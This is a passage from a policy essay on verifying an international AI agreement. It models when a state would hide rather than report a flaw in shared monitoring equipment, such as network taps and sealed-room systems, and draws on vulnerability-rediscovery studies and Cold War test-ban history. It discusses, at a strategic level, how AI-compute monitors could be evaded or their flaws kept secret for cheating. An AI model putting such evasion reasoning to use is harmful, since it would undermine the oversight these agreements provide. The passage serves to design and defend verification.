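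Lucid Computing's test racks show how to keep a developer from controlling the tests of its own technology. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the startup's equipment, which is installed in a government-funded research institute on a cluster that also handles live work. Lucid does not review the red team's test plan in advance, and a publication protocol agreed before testing begins makes it harder to suppress a negative result. But the protocol covers only what the team reports, so it can't reveal an attack that a team member decided to keep secret.

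A treaty system would also produce results too dangerous to publish in full. Daley, who proposed the jointly trusted panel, wants testers to agree in advance on the attacker's powers, disclose who pays them and have others replicate their work. The panel would publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty, and might announce, for example, that a capable state would escape detection between 1% and 20% of the time. Governments could then judge how far to trust a clean verdict without the panel revealing how to escape detection.

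Both governments would also learn from publication that there was a flaw to find, so the panel should try to get it repaired before publishing. Daley accepts that none of this creates assurance if the parties distrust the panel, its handling of their secrets or its account of the results. Such trust took a long time to build in nuclear arms control. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants much shorter cycles for AI, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises.

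#### The best searchers have the most to hide

Intelligence agencies probably have the most skilled attackers and the best laboratories, but they also have the strongest reasons to keep what they find secret. An agency could send competent people to a joint exercise, report a respectable list of minor flaws and hold back the one that mattered. It would also learn how the other side searches. Agencies have a strong temptation to stay silent even before manufacture, when repairs cost least, because the parties could then build the unreported flaw into every device.

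An agency's temptation to hide a flaw depends on what the flaw allows. A's agency generally wants to close leaks in B-built equipment in A's data centers, though it may keep one open to watch for spies. It has much less reason to reveal a way for A to cheat. The parties could therefore ask each agency to search the other side's devices for flaws that allow spying, and rely mainly on universities, experts from third countries and the technical secretariat's own staff to find flaws that allow cheating. AI tools that search for flaws make this division more realistic by letting a small secretariat examine a design far more thoroughly than its size would suggest. It would still lack the agencies' laboratories and their experience of attacking hardware.

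Joint testing can help even if the agencies withhold flaws they find. Once the other teams have found and repaired what they can, a flaw that an agency keeps secret is useful to it only if everyone else missed it. The parties can't force the agency to reveal such flaws, but they can make them rarer and harder to find.

### What a proof of correctness leaves out

Formal verification goes further than testing. Engineers write down exactly what a program must do and prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input, and a computer checks each step of the proof. In 2009, researchers published such a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still described the method as labor-intensive but thought AI might reduce the cost. AI systems can now write many of these proofs, so the parties could reasonably require proofs for far more of the software.

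A proof removes programming errors that make the software depart from its specification, including many of the memory errors that attackers have traditionally exploited. A state that had been saving such an error to exploit would lose it without anyone reporting it. Neither government needs to trust the other's engineers, because each can verify the proof with its own checker. Harack points out that all parties can inspect every byte of the code, while nobody can examine a human inspector that completely.

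The method works best on small programs, and Cankaya's design tries to keep the critical parts small. Commercial AI chips would re-run a computation without access to the result the prover had claimed, so a compromised chip could not just copy the expected answer. A much simpler trusted device would then compare the two results. The design would also ease the conflict over commercial parts, since an agency could keep some flaws in those chips secret for other purposes with less damage to the agreement.

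Several kinds of flaw would remain:

- **A wrong specification.** If the rules for the tap overlook some traffic, a proof will confirm that the tap follows those rules perfectly. The flaw that A's engineers found could be exactly of this kind.
- **Hardware.** A proof about software assumes that the chip carries out its instructions correctly. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering its chemical composition during manufacture, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.
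- **Installation.** Inspectors still have to confirm that the device in the rack is the one the proof describes, and that no data can go around it.
- **Judgment.** Engineers can prove that a program compares two numbers correctly. They can't prove that an AI inspector will recognize every forbidden use of a model, because nobody can specify "forbidden use" precisely enough.

Proofs would therefore leave fewer flaws for a state to find, but each would be worth more. Many would be in hardware, and few governments other than the two main rivals have the expensive laboratories needed to find them.

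## Whether keeping a flaw secret pays

Keeping a flaw secret makes sense for A only if B is unlikely to find it soon. If B probably will find it, A loses little by having to report it, and even an agency that is free to decide for itself should want the flaw repaired. If B probably won't, A will report the flaw only if the rewards for reporting are large or the penalties for hiding it are heavy. Much of the disagreement between the four approaches therefore depends on how often rivals find the same flaws.

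### A model of the choice

Suppose a secret flaw is worth *b* a year to A, whether A exploits it or keeps it as insurance. B finds the flaw at a rate λ, so B's chance of finding it in a short period, such as a week, is λ times the length of that period in years. When B finds it, A's benefit ends and A suffers a one-time loss *L*. A discounts the future at a rate *r*, so a gain next year counts for slightly less than the same gain today.

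While the flaw stays secret, A gains *b* a year and expects to lose λ*L* a year. The chance that it is still secret after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), and discounting multiplies the value of that moment by e^(−*rt*). Adding up all future years gives:

value of retention = (*b* − λ*L*) / (λ + *r*)

If reporting brings no gain or loss, keeping the flaw secret is worthwhile only when *b* exceeds λ*L*. For a loss of *L* = 10*b*, the break-even rate is λ = 0.1. At a discount rate of 0.05, secrecy is worth about +3.8*b* when λ = 0.059 (a 5.7% chance of rediscovery within a year) and −4*b* when λ = 0.2 (an 18% chance).

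The ratio of *L* to *b* is unknown and depends partly on what B does after finding the flaw. If B reports it, A loses little more than its secret, unless an inquiry shows that A already knew. If B exploits it, A may fall behind in AI while verification wrongly shows that B is complying. Suppose A would lose 20*b* if B exploited the flaw and nothing if B reported it. If B is equally likely to do either, *L* is 10*b*. If B reports nine times out of ten, *L* falls to 2*b* and the break-even rate rises to 0.5. Secrecy is therefore more attractive to A when B is honest, which weakens the hope that good behavior will spread by example.

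Reporting can also bring a reward *R*, such as extra inspections, and a cost *C*, such as the repair bill and embarrassment. (The benefit of having a working tap again is already in the model, because reporting avoids the expected loss λ*L*.) A then keeps the flaw if retention is worth more than *R* − *C*, and the break-even rate becomes:

λ* = (*b* − *r*(*R* − *C*)) / (*L* + *R* − *C*)

With the same numbers, the break-even rate falls from 0.1 to 0.075 if the reward for reporting exceeds its cost by 2*b*, and rises to about 0.14 if the cost exceeds the reward by 2*b*. At λ = 0.12, for example, keeping the flaw secret loses A about 1.2*b*, but A will still do so if reporting would lose it 2*b*. Evidence that secrecy loses on average therefore does not show that states would report.

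### When both states are choosing

In the model, B's behavior is fixed, but B faces the same choice. Moore, Friedman and Procaccia (2010), in *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, analyzed a game between two states that use the same software. A state that finds a flaw can stockpile it or disclose it. If it discloses the flaw, the vendor fixes it and both states get 0. If only one state has the flaw and stockpiles it, that state gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both find it and stockpile it, their advantages cancel out. Each state also loses δ, a number between 0 and 1, whenever the flaw stays unfixed, because criminals may use it. A state that finds a flaw doesn't know whether the other already has it.

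Disclosure by both states is stable in this game only in the extreme case of δ = 1. If A expects B to disclose everything, A risks nothing by stockpiling, because B either misses the flaw, which gives A an advantage, or finds it and has it fixed. Equally skilled states both stockpile if δ is below one third. Above that, one discloses while the other stockpiles. When the states differ in skill, the weaker one is more likely to disclose, because it has less chance of being the only finder. Moore and colleagues also modeled states that attack with the flaws they find, and in that model mutual disclosure is never stable.

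Their results are less bleak when rediscovery is likely. Let ρ be the chance that the other state also finds the flaw. For evenly matched states, their payoffs imply that both stockpile as long as δ is below (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is 0.82 when ρ is 0.1 but only 0.05 when ρ is 0.9. A reward for whichever state reports first could also make mutual disclosure stable, and the reward needed shrinks as rediscovery becomes more likely. It would have to be at least (1 − ρ)(1 − δ). With no harm from criminals, that is 0.9 when ρ is 0.1 and 0.1 when ρ is 0.9.

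The game only partly fits a network tap. Criminals have little use for a tap, which suggests a small δ. But if both states hold a cheating flaw, their advantages don't cancel out, because both may start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. If that race does each of them harm *K*, and there is no other harm, evenly matched states both stockpile only while *K* is below (1 − ρ)/2ρ. To deter them, the harm from the race would have to be 4.5 times the benefit of sole possession at ρ = 0.1, but only half that benefit at ρ = 0.5. The game treats each flaw separately and leaves out retaliation, so it can't show whether states that expect to deal with each other for decades would do better.

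### How often people found the same flaws before AI

Two studies from 2017 provide the best data on λ from before AI transformed the search for flaws. For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data on 207 exploits from a private research group. An exploit is a working attack program built on one or more flaws. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since made public. To imitate an agency that reviews its stockpile once a year and discards whatever has become known, they divided the 14 years of data into one-year windows and calculated the share that became public in each. The median was 5.76% for one-year windows and 0.87% for 90-day windows. Over the whole period, about 40% became public.

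Ablon and Bogart also estimated, from 127 exploits with known dates, that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted no more than 18 months, and another quarter lasted over nine and a half years. None of the features they examined, such as the type of flaw or the operating system, was a statistically significant predictor of how long an exploit would last. An agency would therefore have trouble picking out the flaws that are safe to keep secret.

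RAND's figures support opposite conclusions in the model. The estimated average life of 6.9 years assumes a constant risk of discovery, so it implies a λ of 1/6.9, or 0.145. That is more than twice the rate implied by the median yearly share of 5.7%, and it lies on the other side of the break-even point. The gap is probably due partly to the worst years, which have little effect on a median. The standard deviation across years was 6.79 percentage points, larger than the median. The yearly shares also seem to include exploits whose fate was uncertain or which had stopped working after routine code changes, while the estimate of average life excludes them. Quoting only the median makes secrecy look safer than the full dataset does.

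In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public and company records to collect 2,679 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. Almost all were of high or critical severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties had reported it, which in practice meant before the fix came out. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%. By product, it was 21.9% for Android, 14.0% for Firefox, 10.8% for Chrome and 3.5% for OpenSSL, whose records were poor.

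An earlier version gave a higher range of 15% to 20%, which The Hill reported in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes the same month in *What You See Is What You Get*. Some apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were duplicates that Google's testing software had generated automatically, and others were repeat reports from one person. The revised paper from October 2017 removed them.

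The table converts the annual chances into rates with the formula λ = −ln(1 − chance) and applies the model with *L* = 10*b* and *r* = 0.05.

| Evidence | λ | Value of retention |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median year (5.76%) | 0.059 | +3.8*b* |
| Ablon and Bogart, average life of 6.9 years | 0.145 | −2.3*b* |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome (10.8%) | 0.114 | −0.9*b* |
| Herr and colleagues, all software (12.7%) | 0.136 | −1.9*b* |
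| Herr and colleagues, Android (21.9%) | 0.247 | about −5*b* |

The two studies differ mainly because they looked at different flaws and finders. RAND's data came from professionals who wanted exploits for operational use, and who may have found flaws that most searchers would miss. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported, often for a bounty, and these were probably easier to find on average. The bounty company Bugcrowd told them that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicate reports, compared with 28.1% at the next level down. However, Herr and colleagues probably missed some rediscoveries, because hardly anyone reports a flaw again once its fix is public.

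Neither study measured how often rival governments find the same flaws. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND measured how often secret flaws became public, while critics of secrecy worry most about adversaries who find the flaws and also keep them secret. Ablon and Bogart thought the overlap between such groups could be higher, because they may use similar techniques, or lower, because a group with a few working exploits for a product has little reason to look for more. The closest to direct evidence is a tiny sample, the five serious flaws in a Shadow Brokers leak of NSA tools. Someone else had already found one of them, but Herr and colleagues warned against generalizing from this.

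A constant λ is also a simplification. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other in 2014. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when someone finds a flaw, others rush to search the same part of the code. B could go five years without finding anything in a tap, and then a new technique or a single published flaw could change B's chances within a week.

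### What AI-driven discovery has changed

Both datasets end by 2017, so they are now a historical baseline. The clearest sign of change comes from people who maintain open-source software. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote that these had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. He added that most were now correct, and that duplicate reports of the same flaw from different people now arrived daily, which had never happened before (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026).

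In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things", as Slashdot reported. He concluded that flaws detected by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware, and the project now tells people to treat them as public. At the software company Red Hat, Lang (2026) saw independent groups report the same flaw while it was still under embargo. However, one participant in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) wrote that they had reported about a dozen flaws to a major project and had not yet heard of a duplicate.

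These accounts show that rediscovery has become more common in popular open-source code, but they don't give a new value for λ, because nobody has published how many flaws had only one finder. If rediscovery rose enough to give B a 50% chance of finding A's flaw within a year, λ in the model would be 0.69 and keeping the flaw secret would be worth −8*b*. Even if A lost only 2*b* instead of 10*b* when B found the flaw, A would still be worse off for keeping it secret.

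Anthropic's Project Glasswing has produced the largest public set of numbers on software flaws found by AI. Since April 2026 the company has let other firms use its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in their own software, and has searched open-source projects itself. By November 2, according to Anthropic (2026), its models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source code. Most were still waiting for a human to check them, but outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and fixed 629 of the flaws.

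Anthropic's public ledger of findings is only weak evidence that rediscovery is rare. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined the ledger about five months into the project and found only two entries marked as duplicates. But less than a tenth of the findings had reached maintainers, who are best placed to recognize a duplicate. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Someone else had probably found at least some of these flaws while they waited in Anthropic's queue.

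Whether A's rival would find the same flaws depends on how different their AI systems are. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If that is right, A can't expect a better model to keep it ahead for long. If one state has a clear lead, λ may be low for some months and then rise sharply once the other catches up. A state planning a delayed confession would probably time it for the end of its lead.

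AI can also make reporting a flaw riskier. Ablon and Bogart found that skilled developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and AI has probably shortened that time. B would then have longer to use a reported flaw before engineers replaced the taps. This raises *C* in the model, which can make A less willing to report the flaw even though faster discovery also makes it harder to keep secret.

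### If there are plenty of other flaws

Frequent rediscovery isn't a strong argument for reporting a flaw unless repairing it makes cheating or spying harder. Whether it does depends partly on how common flaws are, and Ablon and Bogart describe an old disagreement about that. Bruce Schneier argued in 2014 that flaws are plentiful, so two searchers will seldom find the same one. The security expert Dan Geer thought they were scarce enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them. If Geer is right, each repair removes a significant share of the flaws attackers can use, whereas if Schneier is right, an attacker who loses one flaw can find another.

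Recent results favor Schneier's view for large programs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 148, according to Techzine. Many people had searched Firefox for flaws for years before that. If the sealed room contains commercial software of similar complexity, fixing one flaw may improve its security very little.

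If flaws are plentiful, A may be almost indifferent between keeping one secret and reporting it, because each flaw matters less to both sides. Suppose there is a 90% chance that B has another flaw that works just as well. The loss from B finding this one then falls from 10*b* to *b*, which by itself raises the break-even rate from 0.1 to 1 and favors secrecy. But A probably has other flaws too, which makes this one worth less to A. If its annual value also falls by 90%, the break-even rate returns to 0.1. The value of retention at λ = 0.059 shrinks from 3.8*b* to about 0.4*b*, so a small reward for reporting or a small repair bill could decide whether A reports.

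The tap is different because its logic is small and fixed. AI tools and joint red teams might find nearly every flaw that a search of its design can reveal, so each repair would restore a good deal of protection. However, the flaws left after such a search would be the ones B is least likely to find, and therefore the ones most worth keeping secret. In a 2015 simulation that Ablon and Bogart cite, the overlap between the flaws different searchers found was 9% in software that nobody had tested for security and 0.08% in more secure software.

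Keeping a software flaw secret therefore looks unwise if current AI models can find it and the drawbacks of reporting it aren't too great. Secrecy could still be worthwhile for an obscure hardware flaw that only a few laboratories could find, because AI helps less with laboratory work than with reading code, at least for now. The Linux and Glasswing figures concern software, so a government would be wrong to use them to dismiss the danger of secret hardware flaws.

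### Measuring rediscovery on a tap

No known published study has measured λ for verification equipment. The parties could measure it before relying on the equipment by giving identical taps and sealed-room systems to several teams that had no contact with one another and used different AI models. Each team would search for flaws for a year and, on the day it found one, publish a hash of the flaw's description. This "hash commitment" would later prove that the description existed on that date, without revealing anything about the flaw. Anthropic's ledger uses the same method, although Garrity noted that it had received only occasional bulk updates, which made some of its dates misleading.

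At the end of the year, the teams would reveal their descriptions and count the matches. Suppose one team found 40 flaws, a second found 30, and 12 matched. The second team would have found 30% of the first team's flaws, which implies a λ of about 0.36. If the searches were independent and all flaws were equally hard to find, the total number of flaws would be about 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. If only two flaws matched, λ would be about 0.05 and the estimated total would be 600. The test would show both how long a secret is likely to last and whether flaws are plentiful or scarce.

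Some flaws are much easier to find than others, so the real total would probably be higher than this estimate. The parties should also report results separately for hardware and software, and for flaws that allow cheating and flaws that allow spying, since high overlap among easy software errors could hide low overlap among the hardware flaws that matter most. Organizers could plant flaws of known difficulty in the test copies and record how long each team took to find them. Intelligence agencies should not supply the teams, because any flaws they held back would make λ look too low.

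Engineers would then repair everything the teams had found and give the equipment to new teams. If the first teams had needed a week to find a working cheat and the new teams needed a year, repairs would clearly be worth making. If the new teams also needed only a week, reporting individual flaws would do little good and the parties would need a different design. The parties should repeat the exercise whenever much stronger AI models appear, because a value of λ measured with last year's tools could be far too low.

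Each government would still have to judge *b* and *L* for itself, but the measurement would narrow their disagreement. If reporting brought no net gain or loss, an agency that wanted to keep a flaw secret would have to argue, at a λ of 0.36, that a year of secrecy was worth more than about a third of the damage from B finding the flaw. At a λ of 0.05, that threshold would fall to a twentieth.

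## How states that reported problems were treated

How much a state loses by reporting a flaw depends on the repair bill, whether the other state believes the report, and whether the other state punishes it for reporting. No state is known to have reported a flaw in AI verification equipment to a rival, but the United States did something similar in January 1959, when it told the Soviet Union that a planned system for detecting nuclear tests was weaker than both had thought. Declassified records show what American officials expected to happen and what actually happened. Governments that report disease outbreaks provide a second set of cases.

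### A detection system based on one explosion

In 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. This Conference of Experts ran from July 1 to August 21, with a single Western team facing delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania, according to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. Underground tests were the hardest problem because explosions and earthquakes look much alike on a distant seismograph. To tell them apart, the experts relied mainly on the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so every station should first record an upward movement, while an earthquake should produce a downward one at some stations.

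The experts recommended 160 to 170 control posts on land, plus ten ships. They expected this network to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion (Richards and Zavales 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). That would have left 20 to 100 unexplained events a year for inspectors to investigate on site. But the experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

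Negotiations for a treaty opened on October 31. That month the United States had finished Hardtack II, another series of tests in Nevada, which included two underground explosions that gave useful seismic data. The strongest signals were only about 60% as large as scientists had expected from Rainier, and the first movement of the ground was also harder to read. Jacobson and Stein (1966) explain in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* that scientists had overestimated Rainier because the seven stations used to measure it tended to give high readings, and because they had disregarded three others in the same area that recorded nothing. The scientists now lowered Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. The scale is logarithmic, so the corrected signal was 10^(−0.19), or about 65%, as strong as they had thought.

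Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so an explosion of any given size could now be mistaken for many more earthquakes. Government seismologists concluded that the experts' claims about 5-kiloton explosions were closer to the truth for 20-kiloton ones. At 5 kilotons, the number of unexplained events would be at least ten times the experts' estimate.

### Telling Moscow before the press

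On December 30, Acting Secretary of State Christian Herter met officials from the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed the weapons. They agreed that the data required them to reopen the question of underground tests. Some journalists already knew about the results, and one White House official pointed out that the public regarded the experts' report as authoritative. But Herter said that publishing the data before the Soviets had seen them would cast doubt on American motives. The AEC's chairman, John McCone, agreed to risk a leak "for the sake of good faith with the Soviets", although he expected it to anger Congress. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, they decided to brief the Soviet delegation on January 5 and make an announcement the next day. James Wadsworth, the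 chief American negotiator, predicted that the Soviets would be suspicious at first but would probably accept the data if the Americans approached them properly.

Jacobson and Stein give other reasons for the decision. President Eisenhower's first reaction was that the government had to tell the truth. Secrecy was also unlikely to last, because many seismic records were public and opponents of a ban could have leaked the rest. The government did not present a remedy along with the data, partly because some State Department officials thought the agencies would never agree on a reasonable one.

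Wadsworth briefed his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, as planned, although the president's science advisers published a statement the same day instead of waiting. Two days later Wadsworth proposed that experts from both sides study the data. Tsarapkin immediately objected, calling the American paper "preliminary and hastily prepared." He said that negotiators needed a fixed basis, and that someone could always produce new information. He also accused the Americans of looking for an excuse to send ten times as many inspection teams. The Soviet government already distrusted the inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that the proposed controls were designed for espionage, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from March 1959.

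The negotiators had agreed on four articles of the treaty in their first 28 meetings but did not agree on another until the 72nd. Wadsworth later wrote that the new data "spread a pall over the negotiations", though the two sides were also deadlocked over whether a government could veto inspections. The talks continued, and both sides made some concessions that winter.

The report also caused trouble in the United States. In *Telegram From the Delegation to the Conference*, the negotiator, Wadsworth, warned Herter in February that Americans had expected the system to protect them adequately, then learned that experts had overrated it. He thought the Senate might reject a treaty even if the Soviets accepted it, so he recommended a recess. Britain, America's ally in the talks, was also unhappy. Its foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, said in March that raising basic new technical conclusions would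 leave the West in "a very unfavorable position". Macmillan wanted any breakdown in the talks to be over the veto instead.

### The Latter hole

By then American scientists had found a more serious problem. Edward Teller, who ran the weapons laboratory at Livermore and strongly opposed a test ban, had asked colleagues to look for ways to evade the Geneva system. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a large enough underground cavity would muffle an explosion, because the surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently. In theory, this "Latter hole" could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, an explosion 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb could then escape detection.

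In January 1959, the same month that Wadsworth briefed Tsarapkin on the Hardtack data, the president's science advisers heard Latter's theory that a cavity could hide an explosion. One adviser, the physicist Hans Bethe, favored a ban and had told the Conference of Experts that this would not work, but he now accepted Latter's argument. The government kept Latter's paper classified until October, partly for fear of teaching the Soviets how to cheat. For much of 1959 the United States was therefore practicing retention, since it knew of a possible way to cheat the system it was negotiating with Moscow and had not formally reported it.

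State Department minutes record that in July the physicist Robert Bacher told officials that hiding a 10-kiloton explosion would take a hole of about a million cubic meters and cost $2 million to $4 million. Nobody knew whether this would work, since there was essentially no experimental evidence for the theory and such a hole might collapse.

A week later, State Department officials circulated a draft plan for telling the Soviets. To avoid the impression that Washington was looking for a pretext to resume testing, they suggested a joint research program and a promise not to test weapons underground during the research, provided that Moscow promised the same. The Pentagon's representative, General Herbert Loper, objected and wanted the promise to cover only tests in the atmosphere.

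James Killian, who had just stepped down as Eisenhower's science adviser, suggested a different order of events. *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky* recommended first disclosing the theory in full, including its uncertainties, and then proposing experiments, including nuclear explosions, to find out how well a cavity worked. The government would put off deciding whether to settle for a ban on atmospheric tests alone. If the Soviets agreed, both sides would get better evidence, and even if they refused, the United States would at least have shown that it wanted to share what it knew. According to State Department minutes, British scientists accepted the theory but doubted that anyone could build such a cavity, and they advised against showing the Soviets a report by Bacher's panel whose judgments were open to technical challenge.

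The Soviets finally agreed to discuss the new data at a meeting of experts in November and December 1959. The scientists disagreed entirely along national lines, as Barth shows. The Soviets said that the American seismographs did not meet the 1958 specifications, and they excluded readings that they considered unreliable. From the same explosions the two sides derived different formulas for the magnitude *M* of an explosion of *Y* kilotons:

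- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For one kiloton, log *Y* is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, and the Soviets eventually estimated 3,000.

Bethe and Latter together presented the theory that setting off a nuclear explosion in an underground cavity would weaken its seismic signal. Soviet scientists replied that a cavity would make no difference or might even strengthen the signal. Their chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, noted that Latter had written a book with Teller opposing a ban, and asked why Latter had come: "To help us finish with the testing of weapons or to prevent that?" Bethe did not want the ban to fail, which should have made him more persuasive, but the meeting still ended without agreement. Barth writes that the Soviets rejected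 the theory as speculation, while Richards and Zavales report that they came to accept it in principle but saw no proof that it would work in practice.

Eisenhower then announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound by its voluntary pause in testing, as the Federation of American Scientists' *US Ends Voluntary Test Ban* (1960) reported. The two sides still moved closer. In February 1960 the Americans proposed a treaty that would exempt small underground tests and set up joint research. In March the Soviets accepted most of it but also wanted a moratorium on the exempted tests.

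By June, State Department minutes show, the Soviet government had disavowed its own scientists' statements about taking part in the research program. According to an American official's summary, the Soviets considered the study of concealment "unnecessary and undesirable", objected to the number of nuclear explosions, and wanted better safeguards against using them to develop weapons. In July, Tsarapkin said the program's real aim was to develop weapons and threatened that the Soviet Union would resume its own tests, the N.Z. Press Association reported. The three governments had still not agreed on how to verify a ban on underground tests when they signed the 1963 treaty.

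### Honest data and mixed motives

The Soviets had some reason to be suspicious. The AEC was the agency most opposed to a test ban, followed by the Defense Department. In December 1958, before Moscow had heard about the new data, the AEC was using them to argue for a ban on atmospheric tests alone. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* shows that by July 1959 the two agencies had drawn up a list of underground weapons tests they wanted to carry out, and that Defense Secretary Neil McElroy later recommended resuming such tests. Teller had encouraged the search for concealment methods because he hoped to convince the president's advisers that the system was unsatisfactory.

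But Killian and Bethe, who also supported disclosure, wanted an agreement. Both camps had reason to tell the Soviets about the data, so Moscow couldn't tell from the disclosure which camp it was dealing with. A promise to stop testing during the research would have been better evidence that Washington wanted an agreement, because an official who mainly wanted to test weapons would have had trouble accepting it. Letting Soviet scientists look inside the research devices would also have helped, but McCone thought American secrecy law made this difficult. Richards and Zavales found that the Pentagon planned to study weapons effects during some of the supposedly seismic explosions, so the Soviet demand for safeguards was reasonable.

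The United States was also selective about what it disclosed. It exploded five nuclear devices at high altitude in August and September 1958. These tests were relevant to the unsolved problem of detecting explosions at that height, but the public learned of them only in March 1959, from the *New York Times*. A rival that discovers such an omission will wonder what else was left out.

The Americans were honest about the data, but their conclusions proved far too pessimistic. In January 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that each year at least 100 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists had found the true number to be close to zero, according to Richards and Zavales. The Soviets had been wrong to refuse to examine the data, but they were closer to the truth about how well seismology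 could monitor a ban.

This case is an imperfect guide to an AI agreement because the Geneva system had not been built. Neither government had replaced its own means of detection with it, and every new estimate affected how many foreign inspectors the Soviet Union would have to admit. If an AI agreement were already in force, a report could lead to a repair that restored the protection both sides had agreed to. B could also check the report more easily, by trying the attack on its own copy of the tap. The Soviet Union couldn't repeat the American measurements at home because it had not yet carried out an underground nuclear explosion. The dispute over seismology is a closer match for claims that B can't test directly, such as an estimate of how much forbidden computing could go undetected by every layer of a system.

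### Countries that report an outbreak

The International Health Regulations bind more than 190 states. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that could become an international health emergency. For most diseases, it asks four questions: whether the effects are serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two is yes, it must report the event, so the risk that other countries will impose restrictions counts as a reason to report.

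The WHO's current health regulations date from 2005, two years after China drew wide criticism for hiding the extent of its SARS epidemic. They offer some protection to countries that report outbreaks. Other governments may go beyond the WHO's advice only if scientific evidence supports their measures and nothing less restrictive would work. A government that seriously disrupts travel must explain its reasons to the WHO within 48 hours. The WHO can ask it to reconsider but has no power to punish it.

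This protection did not help South Africa in 2021. On November 24 the country told the WHO about a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and its scientists announced the discovery the next day. That evening Britain said it would ban flights from South Africa and five neighboring countries. The United States, the European Union and many others imposed restrictions within days, although the WHO advised against travel bans. South Africa's foreign ministry said this was "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Scientists there warned that the loss of flights also threatened deliveries of the chemicals they needed to track the virus.

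Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples taken on November 19 and 23, before South Africa's report. Governments had restricted travel from the countries that looked hardest for the variant, while it was already spreading elsewhere. Britain lifted its ban on December 15 and the United States on December 31. The bans had a legitimate purpose, since even a short delay would give governments time to vaccinate more people. South Africa's scientists still reported two more Omicron subvariants, BA.4 and BA.5, the following spring. But they worked in a fairly open country where the government would have had trouble suppressing the news, so their persistence is weak evidence of what a secretive weapons laboratory would do.

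Research on earlier outbreaks suggests that governments respond to the consequences of reporting. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, studied meningitis reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak linked to the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, and fewer countries reported cases. The drop was largest among countries that had previously reported relatively few cases. After 1996, an international program supplied vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks, and some countries that had not been reporting began to do so. The data can't show what any government intended, but the pattern is what one would expect if penalties discourage reports and useful help encourages them.

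Slow reporting is often innocent, however, so a late report is weak evidence of concealment. Chan and colleagues (2010), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection*, found that the median time between the start of an outbreak and the first public communication about it fell from 40 days in 1996 to 19 in 2009. Much of that delay came before anyone had discovered the outbreak. Even in 2009, discovery took a median of 13.5 days.

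Governments amended the International Health Regulations on June 1, 2024. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* lists a new level of alert called a pandemic emergency, a commitment to solidarity and equity, and a mechanism to coordinate funding for countries' basic health capacities. Poorer countries had struggled to get COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* notes, and the amendments gave the WHO a larger role in improving access to them. The amendments took effect in September 2025, but not for the United States, which had rejected them that July. They may increase the benefits of reporting an outbreak, but they don't compensate a country for the travel bans that follow, and the WHO still can't punish the governments that impose those bans.

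The comparison with AI is loose, because a country that reports an outbreak reveals a danger on its own territory, and its neighbors may have good reason to keep travelers out. A flaw in a shared tap affects B as much as A, so B would have less excuse for punishing A for reporting it, although B might still suspend its own obligations or use the report to justify new export controls.

### What an honest reporter would need

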